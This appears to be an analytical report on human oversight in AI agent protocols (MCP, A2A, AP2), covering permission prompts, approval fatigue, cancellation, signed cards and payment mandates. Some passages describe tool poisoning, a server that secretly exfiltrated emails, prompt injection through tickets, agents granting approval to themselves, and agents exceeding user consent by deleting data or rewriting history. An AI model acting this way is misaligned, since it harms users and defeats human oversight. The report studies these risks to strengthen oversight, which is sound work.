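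In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company, gave them coding work and, partway through, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts. An automated check, in which an AI model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that the check missed, so adding human approval to the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped by less than one percentage point.

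Anthropic sells the product and benefits when agents can work for longer without interruption. The testers were also working in an artificial environment, where a mistake could not damage anything of their own, so they may have been less careful than usual. But independent studies also find that people approve actions carelessly:

- Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often, not less. The sample was not representative, and the answers were self-reported.
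- *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had set the agent to approve actions automatically. These are all cases in which something went wrong, so they cannot show how often a prompt prevented damage.
- Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue.

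People also turn the prompts off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything.

### Sandboxes and automated checks

Some developers of autonomous agents prefer sandboxing, which confines an agent to an isolated environment where it can do little damage. A sandbox works whether or not anyone is paying attention. But someone has to configure it for each new capability, and tools that need access to the network or the rest of the computer break the isolation. A sandbox also offers little protection when a tool is meant to change something outside it. In the Cline example, the server already had permission to delete databases, so isolating the agent on the user's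 laptop would not have saved the customer data.

Anthropic made its automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. Claude Code now departs by default from MCP's recommendation to present confirmation prompts, even though Anthropic created the protocol. The word SHOULD allows this when an implementer has weighed the consequences, and Anthropic has published its reasons. It is much harder to justify a host that forwards every call without any check.

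The experiment with obvious dangers could not reveal that the check sometimes misjudges what a user has agreed to. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. Because the check has to infer what the user meant, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

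Approval fatigue is a stronger argument against asking users to approve everything than against asking them at all. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Part of this gap may be due to people rejecting plans to improve them rather than to prevent harm, but it suggests that they do exercise judgement over larger, less frequent decisions. Wu and colleagues also cite usage data showing that experienced users both approve actions automatically and interrupt the agent more often. Under MCP's rule, someone should be able to deny a call. A user who is watching an agent and has a working stop button arguably can, though only if the call is slow enough to catch.

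Clearer prompts might help as well. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but authorises whatever code is in that file, and uninformative requests like this contributed to 31 of the 290 reports of file damage. Stating the consequences, such as "this will permanently delete 40 files", would give users something to judge. However, most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command, so better wording is unlikely to be enough if prompts remain frequent.

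Letting users set rules in advance does not easily solve the problem either. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules the participants wrote themselves blocked fewer excessive actions than requiring their approval for each action or leaving the decisions to an AI model.

Tools whose actions can be undone reduce the need for human approval. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, in more than half of the responses developers wanted agents whose actions are limited, visible or reversible. A server could show a preview before deleting anything, or keep deleted records for 30 days, so that a mistaken approval would do less harm.

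A host that asks for approval only before irreversible actions must first recognise those actions. Annotations are the easiest way to do this, but most of the tools in Afsar's sample had none, and under the specification's defaults the host would prompt the user about all of those. To prompt less often, the host would have to assess each call from the tool's name, description and inputs, as an automated check does, and it would sometimes be wrong.

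## Unused and withdrawn features in agent protocols

Elicitation is rare among MCP servers, but it is still part of the protocol. Three older features, sampling, roots and protocol-level logging, may soon be removed. MCP's maintainers deprecated them in the version of 28 July 2026, so they still work, but new software should not adopt them. Each feature gave the host, or the person using it, some influence over a server or some view of what the server was doing.

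The maintainers give their reasons in SEP-2577, a proposal published by the Model Context Protocol project. They want a small core specification because every extra feature burdens the developers of clients and servers.

| Feature | What it does | Main reasons for dropping it | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | A server asks the host's model to produce text | Few clients support it, and it is complex to build | The server calls an AI company's model directly |
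| Roots | A host tells a server which directories to work in | Few clients support it, and servers need not respect it | Directories in tool inputs, resource addresses or the server's settings |
| Logging | A server sends the host messages about its work | Standard logging tools are better suited to the job | The server's error output, or OpenTelemetry, a common system for monitoring data |

### Sampling

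Some servers need a language model to do their job. Suppose a server searches a company's support tickets, and a user wants a summary of 200 complaints. In the July 2026 version of MCP, sampling works like this:

1. The host calls the server's summary tool.
2. The server replies that it needs more input, and includes the tickets and a request to summarise them.
3. The host shows this request to the user, who can approve or refuse it.
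4. If the user approves, the host chooses a model, runs the request and repeats the original call with the model's answer attached.
5. The server returns the finished summary.

The user can therefore see what the server wants to send to a model, and the host decides which company's model receives it.

Sampling had been in MCP since November 2024, so its low adoption was not due to novelty. SEP-2577 attributes the low adoption to complexity and lists human approval first among the requirements for a correct implementation. The other requirements are logic for choosing a model, security precautions and, more recently, support for models that call tools while they answer. The proposal does not show how much each requirement contributed, and it cites a table of client features without giving a count.

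The approval step also made sampling harder to build than its main alternative, in which the server calls an AI company's model directly and needs no approval from the host's user.

SEP-2577 recommends the unsupervised route as the replacement and notes that it gives the server full control over the choice of model and its settings. The host loses that control. In the example, the user can still refuse the original tool call, but once the call goes ahead, the server can send the tickets to any AI company, and the host sees only the returned summary.

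Sampling gave honest developers a standard way to let users see and refuse a model request, and MCP offers no equivalent replacement. The control was never strong, because it could not stop a server from passing on data it already held.

### Roots

Roots let a host give a server a list of folders to work in, such as a single project folder. But MCP treated the list as "informational guidance", so a server could ignore it and open the user's tax records without breaking the protocol. Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, a migration guide published by the Agentic AI Foundation, writes that roots were dropped because they made little sense for remote servers, which cannot see the user's folders.

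The suggested replacements differ in strength. If the user names the project folder in the server's settings, a well-built server can reject every path outside that folder, and the model cannot change the setting through an ordinary tool call. If the folder is a tool input, the model chooses it on each call and can choose the wrong one. Only the operating system's permissions or a sandbox can restrain a malicious server under either method.

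Little is lost here, and users may get a stronger control if developers choose settings over tool inputs. The main loss is convenience. A host could previously notify a server when the user switched projects, but the July version of the Model Context Protocol removed this notice immediately, under a separate proposal, according to the protocol's changelog.

### Logging

With protocol-level logging, a server can send the host a message such as "40 records skipped", marked with a severity level. Hosts used to set the level with a separate command. The July version removed that command too, and a host now has to ask for log messages in each request. If it doesn't, the server MUST NOT send any for that request.

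What happens to this control depends on who runs the server. A server on the user's computer can write to its error output, which the host can capture because the host started the server. A company that runs both the host and the server may be better off with OpenTelemetry, because MCP now documents how to pass tracing identifiers between the two, which lets the company match their records. But if another company runs the server, OpenTelemetry sends the records wherever that company chooses, and the user has no standard way to receive them.

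Even under the old system, the server controlled what was reported, so its log was never independent evidence of what it had done. The host can still record every call itself, and most MCP applications keep their own record of at least some activity.

### The security case and the timetable

The maintainers argue that removing sampling, roots and logging will make MCP more secure. A hostile server can use sampling to plant instructions in the host model's input or to extract data through the model. Roots give servers information about the user's files, which could help them look for files outside the intended folders. The maintainers see little security effect from logging.

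The argument about sampling is reasonable, particularly for hosts that would have built sampling without a proper approval step. But it covers only the risk to the host. If one of the 200 tickets contains hostile instructions, they can still mislead the server's own model, and the result still reaches the host as tool output. SEP-2577 finds no new security concerns, but it does not discuss model calls that the user cannot see.

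According to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features*, the maintainers can remove all three features from the first version released on or after 28 July 2027, but may wait longer. Programs that agree to use an older version of MCP will keep the features. The maintainers considered turning the features into optional extensions, but decided that adapting the existing software kits would be too complex and error-prone.

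Use of the three features will probably fall this year because new implementations SHOULD NOT add them, so low use in 2027 will be poor evidence of whether anyone wanted them. The maintainers chose these features because they had the weakest adoption for their complexity and had alternatives outside the protocol. Low adoption alone cannot explain the choice, since MCP kept elicitation, which few servers use either. Without elicitation, a server would have no comparable way to ask a question inside the host's own window.

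### Optional fields in Agent Cards

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets one agent give work to another, possibly one belonging to a different company. Google introduced it in April 2025 and later gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) reports that more than 100 technology companies support it.

Before a client agent sends work to a remote agent, it reads the remote agent's Agent Card, a file that gives the agent's name, skills and network address. The client can often find the card at a standard location on the remote agent's website. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires every remote agent to provide a card. Eight of the card's 14 main fields are compulsory. The optional fields include those that list the ways a client can prove its identity and those that hold digital signatures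 for the card.

A remote agent MUST authenticate each request according to the requirements it has declared, so the rule has little effect on an agent that declares none. But the agent's owner has good reason to require a login, since strangers could otherwise use the agent's computing time or reach its data. Signing an agent's card mainly protects the client, so authentication should spread more easily than signatures.

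### What a signature on a card proves

A signature covers the whole card except the signature field itself:

1. The publisher puts the card's contents into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces.
2. It signs the result with a private key and adds the signature to the card. It also names the key and can include a web address for the matching public key.
3. The client puts the card it received into the same form, obtains the public key and checks the signature.

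If anyone has changed the card since then, for example by replacing the address to which clients send their work, the check fails.

An attacker could replace the whole card, sign the new one with a different key and include that key's address, and the signature would be valid. The client therefore needs an independent way to check that the key belongs to the right company, such as a list of keys it already trusts. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) likewise distinguishes knowing that a card is intact from deciding whether to give work to its signer. A signature also cannot show that the card is accurate, because a company can sign a false description of its own agent.

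Signatures add less protection when a client downloads a card directly from the agent's website, since encryption already protects the file in transit. They are more useful for copies held in registries, or when an intruder controls the website but does not have the signing key.

Publishers MAY sign their cards, and clients SHOULD verify at least one signature before trusting a card. In AG2, a framework for building agents, developers have to turn on signing and verification separately, according to AG2's *Card Signing*. As long as clients accept unsigned cards, an attacker can delete the signature. Content Credentials have the same weakness.

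Signed cards are too new to call a failure. A2A added the signature field in version 0.3, in July 2025, but did not specify exactly how to create and check a signature until version 1.0, in March 2026. The JavaScript software development kit for version 1.0 was not generally available until 22 July 2026.

One of Google's own products suggests that the signature field could be lost in practice. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* describes a "trimmed version" of the card with five fields, none for signatures or authentication methods. The product may handle security elsewhere, but a client that received only this version could not check the original signature.

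### A survey of 36.1 million domains

Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, searched 36.1 million internet domains for public Agent Cards and found 310 valid ones, or about one for every 116,000 domains. They do not report how often publishers signed these cards or declared a way to authenticate.

Counting those fields would be informative even with only 310 cards. If none were signed, and the cards were a random sample of public cards, the share of all public cards that are signed would probably be below 1%. If half were signed, the margin of error would be about six percentage points.

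But the 310 cards are not a random sample of A2A agents. The researchers checked registered domains, so they probably missed agents on subdomains such as `agents.example.com`. They also counted only cards with all eight fields that version 1.0 requires. One of those fields replaced the single network address in older cards, so an agent that published only a version 0.3 card would not have been counted.

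The survey's largest gap is probably private use, since clients can get cards from a registry or their own settings instead of a public file. Microsoft (2026) promotes A2A for sharing a company's internal agents across teams or with outside partners. Such agents may require a login more often than public ones, and may need signatures less because the same administrators can configure both sides. The survey therefore shows that public cards are rare at the standard address, which doesn't establish that A2A is rarely used.

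The researchers also had two people judge the text of each card. After discussing their disagreements, the pair classed 282 cards as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. Signatures would not have changed these judgements, because they concerned what the cards claimed, not who had published them.

### Cancelling a task

In A2A, a client can ask a remote agent to cancel a task by sending the task's ID. Every implementation has to support this request, but the agent only has to attempt the cancellation. Success is "not guaranteed", because the task may already have finished or the agent may not support cancellation at that stage. The agent replies with the task's new status or an error. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* includes a similar condition, telling clients to expect no more updates after a cancellation "if supported".

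Agents need some freedom in how they respond to a cancellation request. No agent can recall an email it has already sent, and one that is halfway through moving a database might do more damage by stopping than by finishing. But A2A sets no deadline for trying to cancel a task, and the client has to rely on the agent's report of whether the task was cancelled. The client can't check this from the task's updates, because they stop both when a task is cancelled and when the agent keeps working without reporting.

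The problem grows when agents delegate. Suppose a travel agent program passes a hotel booking to a second agent, and the user then cancels the trip. The rules for the cancel request do not require the travel agent to pass the cancellation on, so it can mark its own task as cancelled while the second agent still books the room.

Cancellation is similarly limited in MCP. The optional Tasks extension, for long-running work, lets a host request cancellation, but Jaiswal describes this as cooperative, meaning the server complies when it can. In both protocols, an operator who needs a dependable stop has to test it on each remote system, as with any rarely used command.

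### Pausing for a person

A remote agent can interrupt its own work in two ways. It can mark a task as needing input, for example when a request to book a flight does not name a destination. It can also mark a task as needing authorisation, because it lacks a login or seeks human approval before a destructive action.

In the A2A protocol, the remote agent decides whether to pause a task or ask for approval. The client has no command to pause a running task and no standard field for requiring approval before certain actions. It can write "ask me before you delete anything" in its message, but the agent may misread or ignore this like any other instruction. The protocol's mandatory rules for these requests apply once the agent has decided to ask through the client. It must then change the task's status and normally explain what it needs.

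AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* gives an example of how an authorisation request could reach a person. An engineer asks a coordinating agent to find out why an online checkout is slow and to fix it if that is safe. The coordinator passes the work to a specialist agent, which plans to restart the payment service. The specialist marks its task as needing authorisation, the coordinator does the same with its own task, and the engineer sees the request.

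This works only if every agent in the chain cooperates. The specialist has to recognise that a restart needs approval. The coordinator can then pass the request up, but A2A also lets it grant the authorisation itself or get it from another agent, so a step that looks like human approval may not involve a human. The same is true of the MCP tools that accept a confirmation written by the model.

The client can also lose track of the task after approval. If the specialist receives its authorisation through another channel, it can resume without waiting for a message from the coordinator. A coordinator that has not subscribed to updates or kept checking may not notice that work has resumed. The task's history may not show this later either, because the remote agent decides which messages to keep.

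According to AGNTCY, which develops identity software for agents and so has an interest in pointing out what A2A lacks, A2A does not define what an approval covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. A working draft of the specification warns agents not to assume that one approval covers later messages about the same task, but it leaves the details to developers.

The other gap makes automatic checks difficult. An MCP call names the tool, so a host can hold every call to `delete_records` until the user approves it. An A2A message has no standard field for the requested skill or action, so the remote agent works it out from the message's contents. Software between the two agents would have to interpret those contents before it could apply the same rule. AGNTCY proposes an optional extension in which the client would name the operation in advance, but nobody has registered such an extension.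 A remote agent that did not support it would ignore the declaration and carry on.

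## Ways to make oversight provisions binding in agent protocols

To make an oversight provision binding in an agent protocol, someone has to build it into software by default or penalize companies that leave it out. Software makers can change defaults quickly. Registries, payment networks and governments can penalize companies, but only for failures they can detect.

### Defaults in software kits

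Many developers build agents with software development kits, so a kit's default decides what happens when they never think about approval. None of the kits that Yao and colleagues examined asked for approval by default. A kit maker could change this as follows:

1. The kit reads the annotations on each tool and treats an unlabelled tool as destructive.
2. Before it calls a destructive tool, it runs an approval step that the developer has written.
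3. If the developer has not written one, the kit refuses the call and explains how to add the step or turn the check off.

Yao and colleagues estimate that a similar default in finished applications would eliminate most unapproved destructive calls. Kochar and colleagues built prototypes that show how such a check could work. In one, an agent booking a weekend trip could take six actions, including buying a non-refundable ticket and sending the user's passport details to an airline. Under the platform's default settings, four went ahead without approval. In the safer version, the agent had to ask before doing anything the user had not already allowed, and it declined the action if the user was unavailable. In another prototype, an update added an email tool and a behaviour tracker to an assistant six months after the user signed up, and the check kept both switched off until the user approved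 them.

The researchers wrote every part of these systems and left user studies to later work, so the prototypes show that safe defaults are feasible but not that people would keep them on. With the check on, an agent working overnight would stop at its first question, and a developer who found this annoying could turn the check off or switch to a less strict kit.

MCP's maintainers have some influence over SDK developers because they rate SDKs in three tiers. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* requires a top-tier SDK to implement every non-experimental feature, including optional ones such as elicitation. This makes elicitation easier for hosts to support, although a host's developer can still leave it unused.

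### A declaration that the host asks

Servers that fail closed also block some calls that users have already approved in the host. MCP could reduce this problem by adding a capability that hosts declare if they obtain human approval before destructive calls. Hosts already list their capabilities in every request, so the extra field would add little overhead.

Gemini CLI already prompts its users, so it could make this declaration, and a server would then accept its deletion requests. Cline does not prompt by default, so it could not truthfully make the declaration, and the server would refuse its requests. This would make refusal more practical for server developers, because they would no longer be turning away careful hosts.

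But the server could not check the declaration. A host maker whose users complained about refused calls could add the field without adding a prompt, much as websites sent false P3P policies to keep browsers from blocking their cookies. The declaration would help honest developers coordinate but would not restrain dishonest ones. A server that needs proof would need a signed approval for the specific action, as some payment protocols now require.

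### What conformance tests can check

A conformance test is a program that plays one side of an exchange and checks how the other side responds. Carleton (2026), an MCP core maintainer at Anthropic, notes that the 28 July 2026 version of the protocol was the first for which new features needed such tests.

Model Context Protocol's *Require Conformance Tests for Standards Track SEPs to Reach Final Status* makes a proposal's sponsor responsible for ensuring that a file lists every MUST and SHOULD in the proposal, with either a test or a reason for having none. Breaking a MUST counts as a failure, while breaking a SHOULD produces only a warning. The requirement covers behaviour that the other side can detect, such as messages and error codes, but not rules about what a client shows its user.

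The testing requirement would hardly apply to MCP's rule on human approval. The rule is only a recommendation (a SHOULD), and it concerns what the host displays, which a tester at the other end of the connection cannot see. It also predates the testing requirement, which is not retroactive.

A rule about the server's reply would be easier to test than one about prompts. A test client could connect without declaring support for elicitation, call a deletion tool on dummy data and check that the server returns an error. If MCP's maintainers want a binding approval rule, a MUST that servers refuse destructive calls from such clients would be a better start than stronger wording about prompts. The test would still need a way to identify destructive tools, and a developer could evade the test by mislabelling one.

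Top-tier kits must pass all the tests, but second-tier kits need to pass only 80%, so a second-tier kit could fail every test of one small control and keep its rating. Finished products matter more than kits, and in a September 2026 talk Carleton introduced hosted tests that developers can run on their own live clients and servers. Running them is voluntary, but a large customer could ask for the results before buying.

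To find out whether a host prompts its user, someone has to install it, connect it to a dummy server and watch what happens when the model calls a destructive tool. A testing company could do this for the most popular hosts after each major release. This testing would be slower than an automated protocol test, but it would measure the behaviour people care about.

### Registries, app stores and cloud platforms

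The operators of MCP's official registry could refuse to list servers whose tools have no annotations. This would matter only if hosts refused to connect to unlisted servers, because otherwise an excluded developer would lose little. The registry is not yet ready for this role. Bucknall and colleagues report that it relies on community moderation and has postponed source-code scanning and defences against tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions for the model.

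A registry that checks only that annotations exist would repeat Internet Explorer's mistake with P3P. It could instead run each tool in a sandbox and compare the tool's behaviour with its annotations, but it would have to repeat the test for every update. A test at the time of listing would have missed the change to an unofficial server for the email service Postmark, which had built up trust over 15 versions before its developer added code that secretly copied users' emails to an outside server.

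Bucknall and colleagues suggest free, automated certification, with software kits that warn users when an agent connects to an uncertified server. Browsers introduced similar warnings for websites without HTTPS. A warning is less disruptive than refusing the connection, but people who approve most prompts without reading them would probably ignore many warnings too.

An app store could apply a similar rule to hosts, since its reviewers can run an app and see whether it asks before deleting something. The rule would not cover command-line tools and other agents that people install directly. Cloud companies can set rules for the business agents that run on their platforms. Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek do not use A2A in their own products, but Kochar and colleagues note that these companies' models work in A2A agents on platforms such as Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore and Microsoft's Foundry.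 A platform could require signed Agent Cards or hold certain actions for approval, whatever the model's maker preferred, but it would risk losing customers to a competitor with fewer rules.

### Signed mandates in AP2

Payment networks may have the strongest position, because a merchant that cannot accept cards loses sales immediately. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced, gives merchants signed evidence that a person authorised an agent's purchase. This evidence is called a mandate. Suppose someone tells an agent to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100, and then goes to bed. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase works roughly like this:

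1. The agent writes down the conditions, and a "trusted surface" shows them to the user. This is a screen that ordinary code controls, with no language model involved.
2. The user approves, and the agent receives two signed "open" mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. Both contain the agent's public key, so another agent cannot use them.
3. When the price falls to $95, the merchant signs a description of the order and sends it to the agent.
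4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates tied to that exact order.
5. The company that holds the user's payment details checks the payment mandates and releases a credential for this purchase.
6. The merchant checks the purchase mandates against the order and the user's conditions. If everything matches, it completes the sale and sends a receipt.

If the user is present, they approve the final order themselves and the open mandates are unnecessary.

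The merchant MUST receive a mandate before it completes the sale, and must check it with ordinary code even if an AI model handles the rest of the conversation. This is a much stronger control than an MCP prompt because the party carrying out the action can examine the evidence.

The evidence has limits, however. The merchant can accept a signature from the user's own credential or rely on a list of trusted agent companies. If it relies on the list, it has to trust that the agent company asked the user. One company may also run both the agent and the trusted surface. AP2 forbids an agent from using the same open mandate for several orders, but a single merchant cannot see whether the agent has also used the mandate elsewhere. The company that releases the payment credentials is better placed to notice.

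Many online card purchases go through 3-D Secure, a system in which the bank looks for signs of a human customer and tends to block the purchase if it cannot confirm them. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, a law firm's analysis, explains that an agent produces no typing or screen activity, so the bank may ask for a code sent by text message. The agent cannot receive the code, and the purchase fails. Payment companies therefore had a commercial reason to develop mandates, which give agents another way to prove they have permission. MCP hosts have not faced comparable refusals that would push them to prove they asked the user for permission.

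### Who pays for an agent's mistake

A merchant breaches AP2 by completing a sale without a mandate, but the protocol does not specify who bears the loss. It is meant to provide evidence that helps payment networks settle liability, and it leaves dispute procedures to others. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) notes that AP2 does not define reimbursement.

Existing card rules fill some of the gap. Chargeflow, which helps merchants fight disputed payments, describes the merchant's position and a Visa rule from October 2026 in its guide *AI Agent Chargeback Liability*. FBT Gibbons covers Mastercard and stablecoins (digital tokens designed to hold a steady value). The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments* reports American Express's promise to customers.

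| Payment method | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|
| Online card payments in general | The merchant, unless it wins the dispute or an authenticated payment shifts fraud losses to the card issuer |
| Visa | The cardholder is responsible for a registered agent provider's actions, but there is no special procedure for disputes |
| Mastercard | Its public transaction rules did not mention agents as of April 2026 |
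| American Express | It has promised to cover mistaken purchases by registered agents |
| Stablecoins sent through Coinbase's x402 protocol | Probably the buyer, who has no right to reverse the payment |

If a customer disputes a sale that a merchant completed without a mandate, the merchant will often bear the loss because it has less evidence to defend itself. But a valid mandate does not guarantee that the merchant will win.

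US law also leaves it unclear who bears the loss when an agent makes a bad purchase. FBT Gibbons gives the example of a person who asks an agent for a replacement filter and gets the wrong one at double the price. Because the person gave the agent access to the account, the payment may not count as "unauthorised" under the federal rules on electronic transfers, and the usual protection may not apply. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* describes the split of liability between merchants, card issuers and agent platforms as largely unresolved beyond simple fraud. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* reported that a New York enforcement attorney wanted AI providers to bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

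A card network could settle much of this by ruling that merchants who check a valid mandate are protected from certain disputes and those who do not are liable. As an invented example, suppose a merchant loses $100 on each such dispute and checking a mandate costs 5 cents. Checking would pay for itself if it prevented at least one loss in every 2,000 orders. The rule would also give agent companies a reason to support mandates, since merchants would start refusing agents that lacked them.

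Adams (2026), in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce*, reports that Visa and Mastercard are working with the payments company Ant International on a shared way to identify agents. The drawback of relying on these card networks is that a few private companies would decide which agents can shop.

### Article 14 and official standards

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. The supplier must build these measures in or tell its customer which ones to put in place. Suppliers that break their duties can face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

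These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for AI in listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that already have to meet EU safety rules. Many agents will fall outside both groups. For example, a coding assistant that deletes a database would not normally count as high-risk.

Article 14 covers AI systems, not the messages between them, but it could still affect protocols. A company selling a hiring agent would need a way to interrupt the agent and any work it had delegated to other agents. Because A2A does not guarantee cancellation, the company would have to either choose remote agents that stop reliably or avoid delegating the work. If enough suppliers demanded agents that stop reliably, cancellation might improve without any change to A2A's wording.

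The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing harmonised standards for the EU AI Act. A supplier that follows one is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. The European Commission asked them to cover human oversight of AI systems, but not agent protocols. A supplier could therefore meet the oversight standard with a stop button in its own product and still have to work out what happens to tasks on another company's servers.

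In the United States, NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. By October, according to Bucknall and colleagues, it had supported a concept paper on identifying and authorising agents and a request for comments on agent security. Neither document is binding. The identity work could still be useful, since an operator cannot hold an agent's owner responsible without knowing who the owner is.

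In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act but not who is legally responsible for it. They call it an open question whether companies that deploy agents should face strict liability (liability without proof of fault), and they propose a legal registry of agents as part of the answer. Strict liability would give companies a strong reason to use oversight features voluntarily, but it could also discourage them from deploying useful agents if they could not insure against the risk.

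### The cost of adding controls later

Bucknall and colleagues argue that security becomes harder to add as a protocol spreads. More software has to change, old and new versions have to work together, and each company waits for others to change first. They point to IPv6, which was standardised in 1998 and still serves only about half of internet users.

In March 2025, MCP gained an optional login system that many server developers found hard to build correctly. Bucknall and colleagues cite a study in which 96.6% of remote servers with logins had a flaw in how they registered clients. That November, MCP moved to a different registration method but kept the old one as a fallback so existing software would still work.

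The second example involves servers that run on the user's own computer. In April 2026, the security company OX Security reported that MCP's official development kits passed the command for starting a server to the operating system without checking it. An attacker who could change a host's settings could therefore run any program. One proposed fix would have restricted hosts to starting verified servers, but it would have broken how every existing local server starts. Anthropic replied that MCP treats a host's settings as trusted and that host developers are responsible for protecting them.

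Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured whether MCP has a security deficit. Their argument is also stronger for some controls than for others. Delay makes signed approvals and verified servers harder to introduce because they need changes on both sides of a connection. A host maker can add an approval prompt in its next update without breaking any server, although prompts become harder to introduce as users get used to working without them.

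### Who controls MCP

Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025, and A2A joined the same foundation in August 2026. Members pay for one of four membership levels. The highest, platinum, is limited to eight companies, currently Amazon's cloud division, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

| Membership level | Seats on the governing board | Seats on the technical committee |
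|---|---|---|
| Platinum | One for each company | One for each company |
| Gold | One shared by all gold members | None |
| Silver and associate | None | None |

For the first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to the charter, new projects and any increase in the number of platinum members, which is limited to eight. Bucknall and colleagues found neither the veto nor the membership limit in two similar Linux Foundation bodies.

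The foundation's board controls the budget, but MCP's maintainers decide what goes into the protocol. Two lead maintainers serve alongside six core maintainers. The lead maintainers have the final say, hold their positions for life, and are the only people who can propose changes to how MCP is governed. The wider community cannot remove them. At the IETF, by contrast, a committee of ten randomly selected participants appoints most of the leadership, and participants can start a process to remove a leader. In practice, the IETF is less open than these rules suggest. Bucknall and colleagues cite an analysis in which the most influential 10% of contributors wrote 32–42% of its draft standards between 2010 and 2019.

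Bucknall and colleagues warn that MCP's leaders could refuse a security measure that conflicts with their employers' interests, though they do not claim that anyone has abused this power. An approval rule that slowed down those employers' products would be an obvious candidate for refusal.

The best argument for a small group is speed. According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) index, the proposal to require conformance tests dates from 27 March 2026. The requirement applied to the version released four months later. The Do Not Track group took more than four years to get its compliance document to the Candidate Recommendation stage. MCP's leaders also work for companies that make major hosts, so they could put a new control into widely used products as soon as they agreed on it. A larger, more representative body might write a better rule, but the same companies might then decline to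 implement it.

The same speed let the maintainers deprecate sampling, along with its approval step, about three and a half months after the proposal to drop it. Bucknall and colleagues accept that concentrated power might help security, but they note that only one of the arrangements, the three-year veto, has an end date. A reasonable compromise would keep the small group and require it to publish its reasons whenever it removes or rejects an oversight feature. Electing some of the core maintainers would go further but would probably slow decisions.

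### Rival protocols and private interfaces

Companies might respond to a mandatory control by leaving the protocol. The failure of OSI, a set of networking standards that governments and large manufacturers backed in the 1980s, is weak evidence for this worry. Formal committees designed OSI in detail before working products existed, and it lost to TCP/IP, which already had users and working software. But OSI failed mainly because it was complex and late, whereas a mandatory control would add one rule to a protocol developers already use.

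A mass move away from MCP looks unlikely. Kochar and colleagues found that 16 of 22 leading technology and AI companies used MCP in their own products, and most of the companies that could launch a serious rival already help run its foundation. A2A is less established. Five of the 22 companies used it, although it was the only protocol for communication between agents that more than one of them used.

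Developers have easier ways to avoid a control than starting a rival protocol. They can keep using an older version of MCP, as banks kept using TLS 1.2, or connect an agent directly to a company's ordinary API. A coding agent that cannot delete a database through an MCP tool may be able to delete it by running a command. An agent that pays through x402 likewise avoids the card networks' rules altogether.

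A mandatory control is easiest to add while a protocol is new, but that is also when users can most easily leave. Once the protocol is established, leaving is harder, but adding a control means changing all the software that depends on it. MCP is probably well enough established to survive a modest requirement, such as making servers refuse destructive calls that nobody has approved. A requirement to sign every tool call would be much more likely to push developers elsewhere.

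The most dangerous actions need a control that works however the request arrives. For example, a database company can require separate approval before anyone deletes a live database, whether the request comes through MCP, a private interface or a typed command. The company can enforce this rule without persuading any host maker to adopt it, and its customers have a clear reason to want it. However, people doing routine maintenance will face the same extra step as agents.
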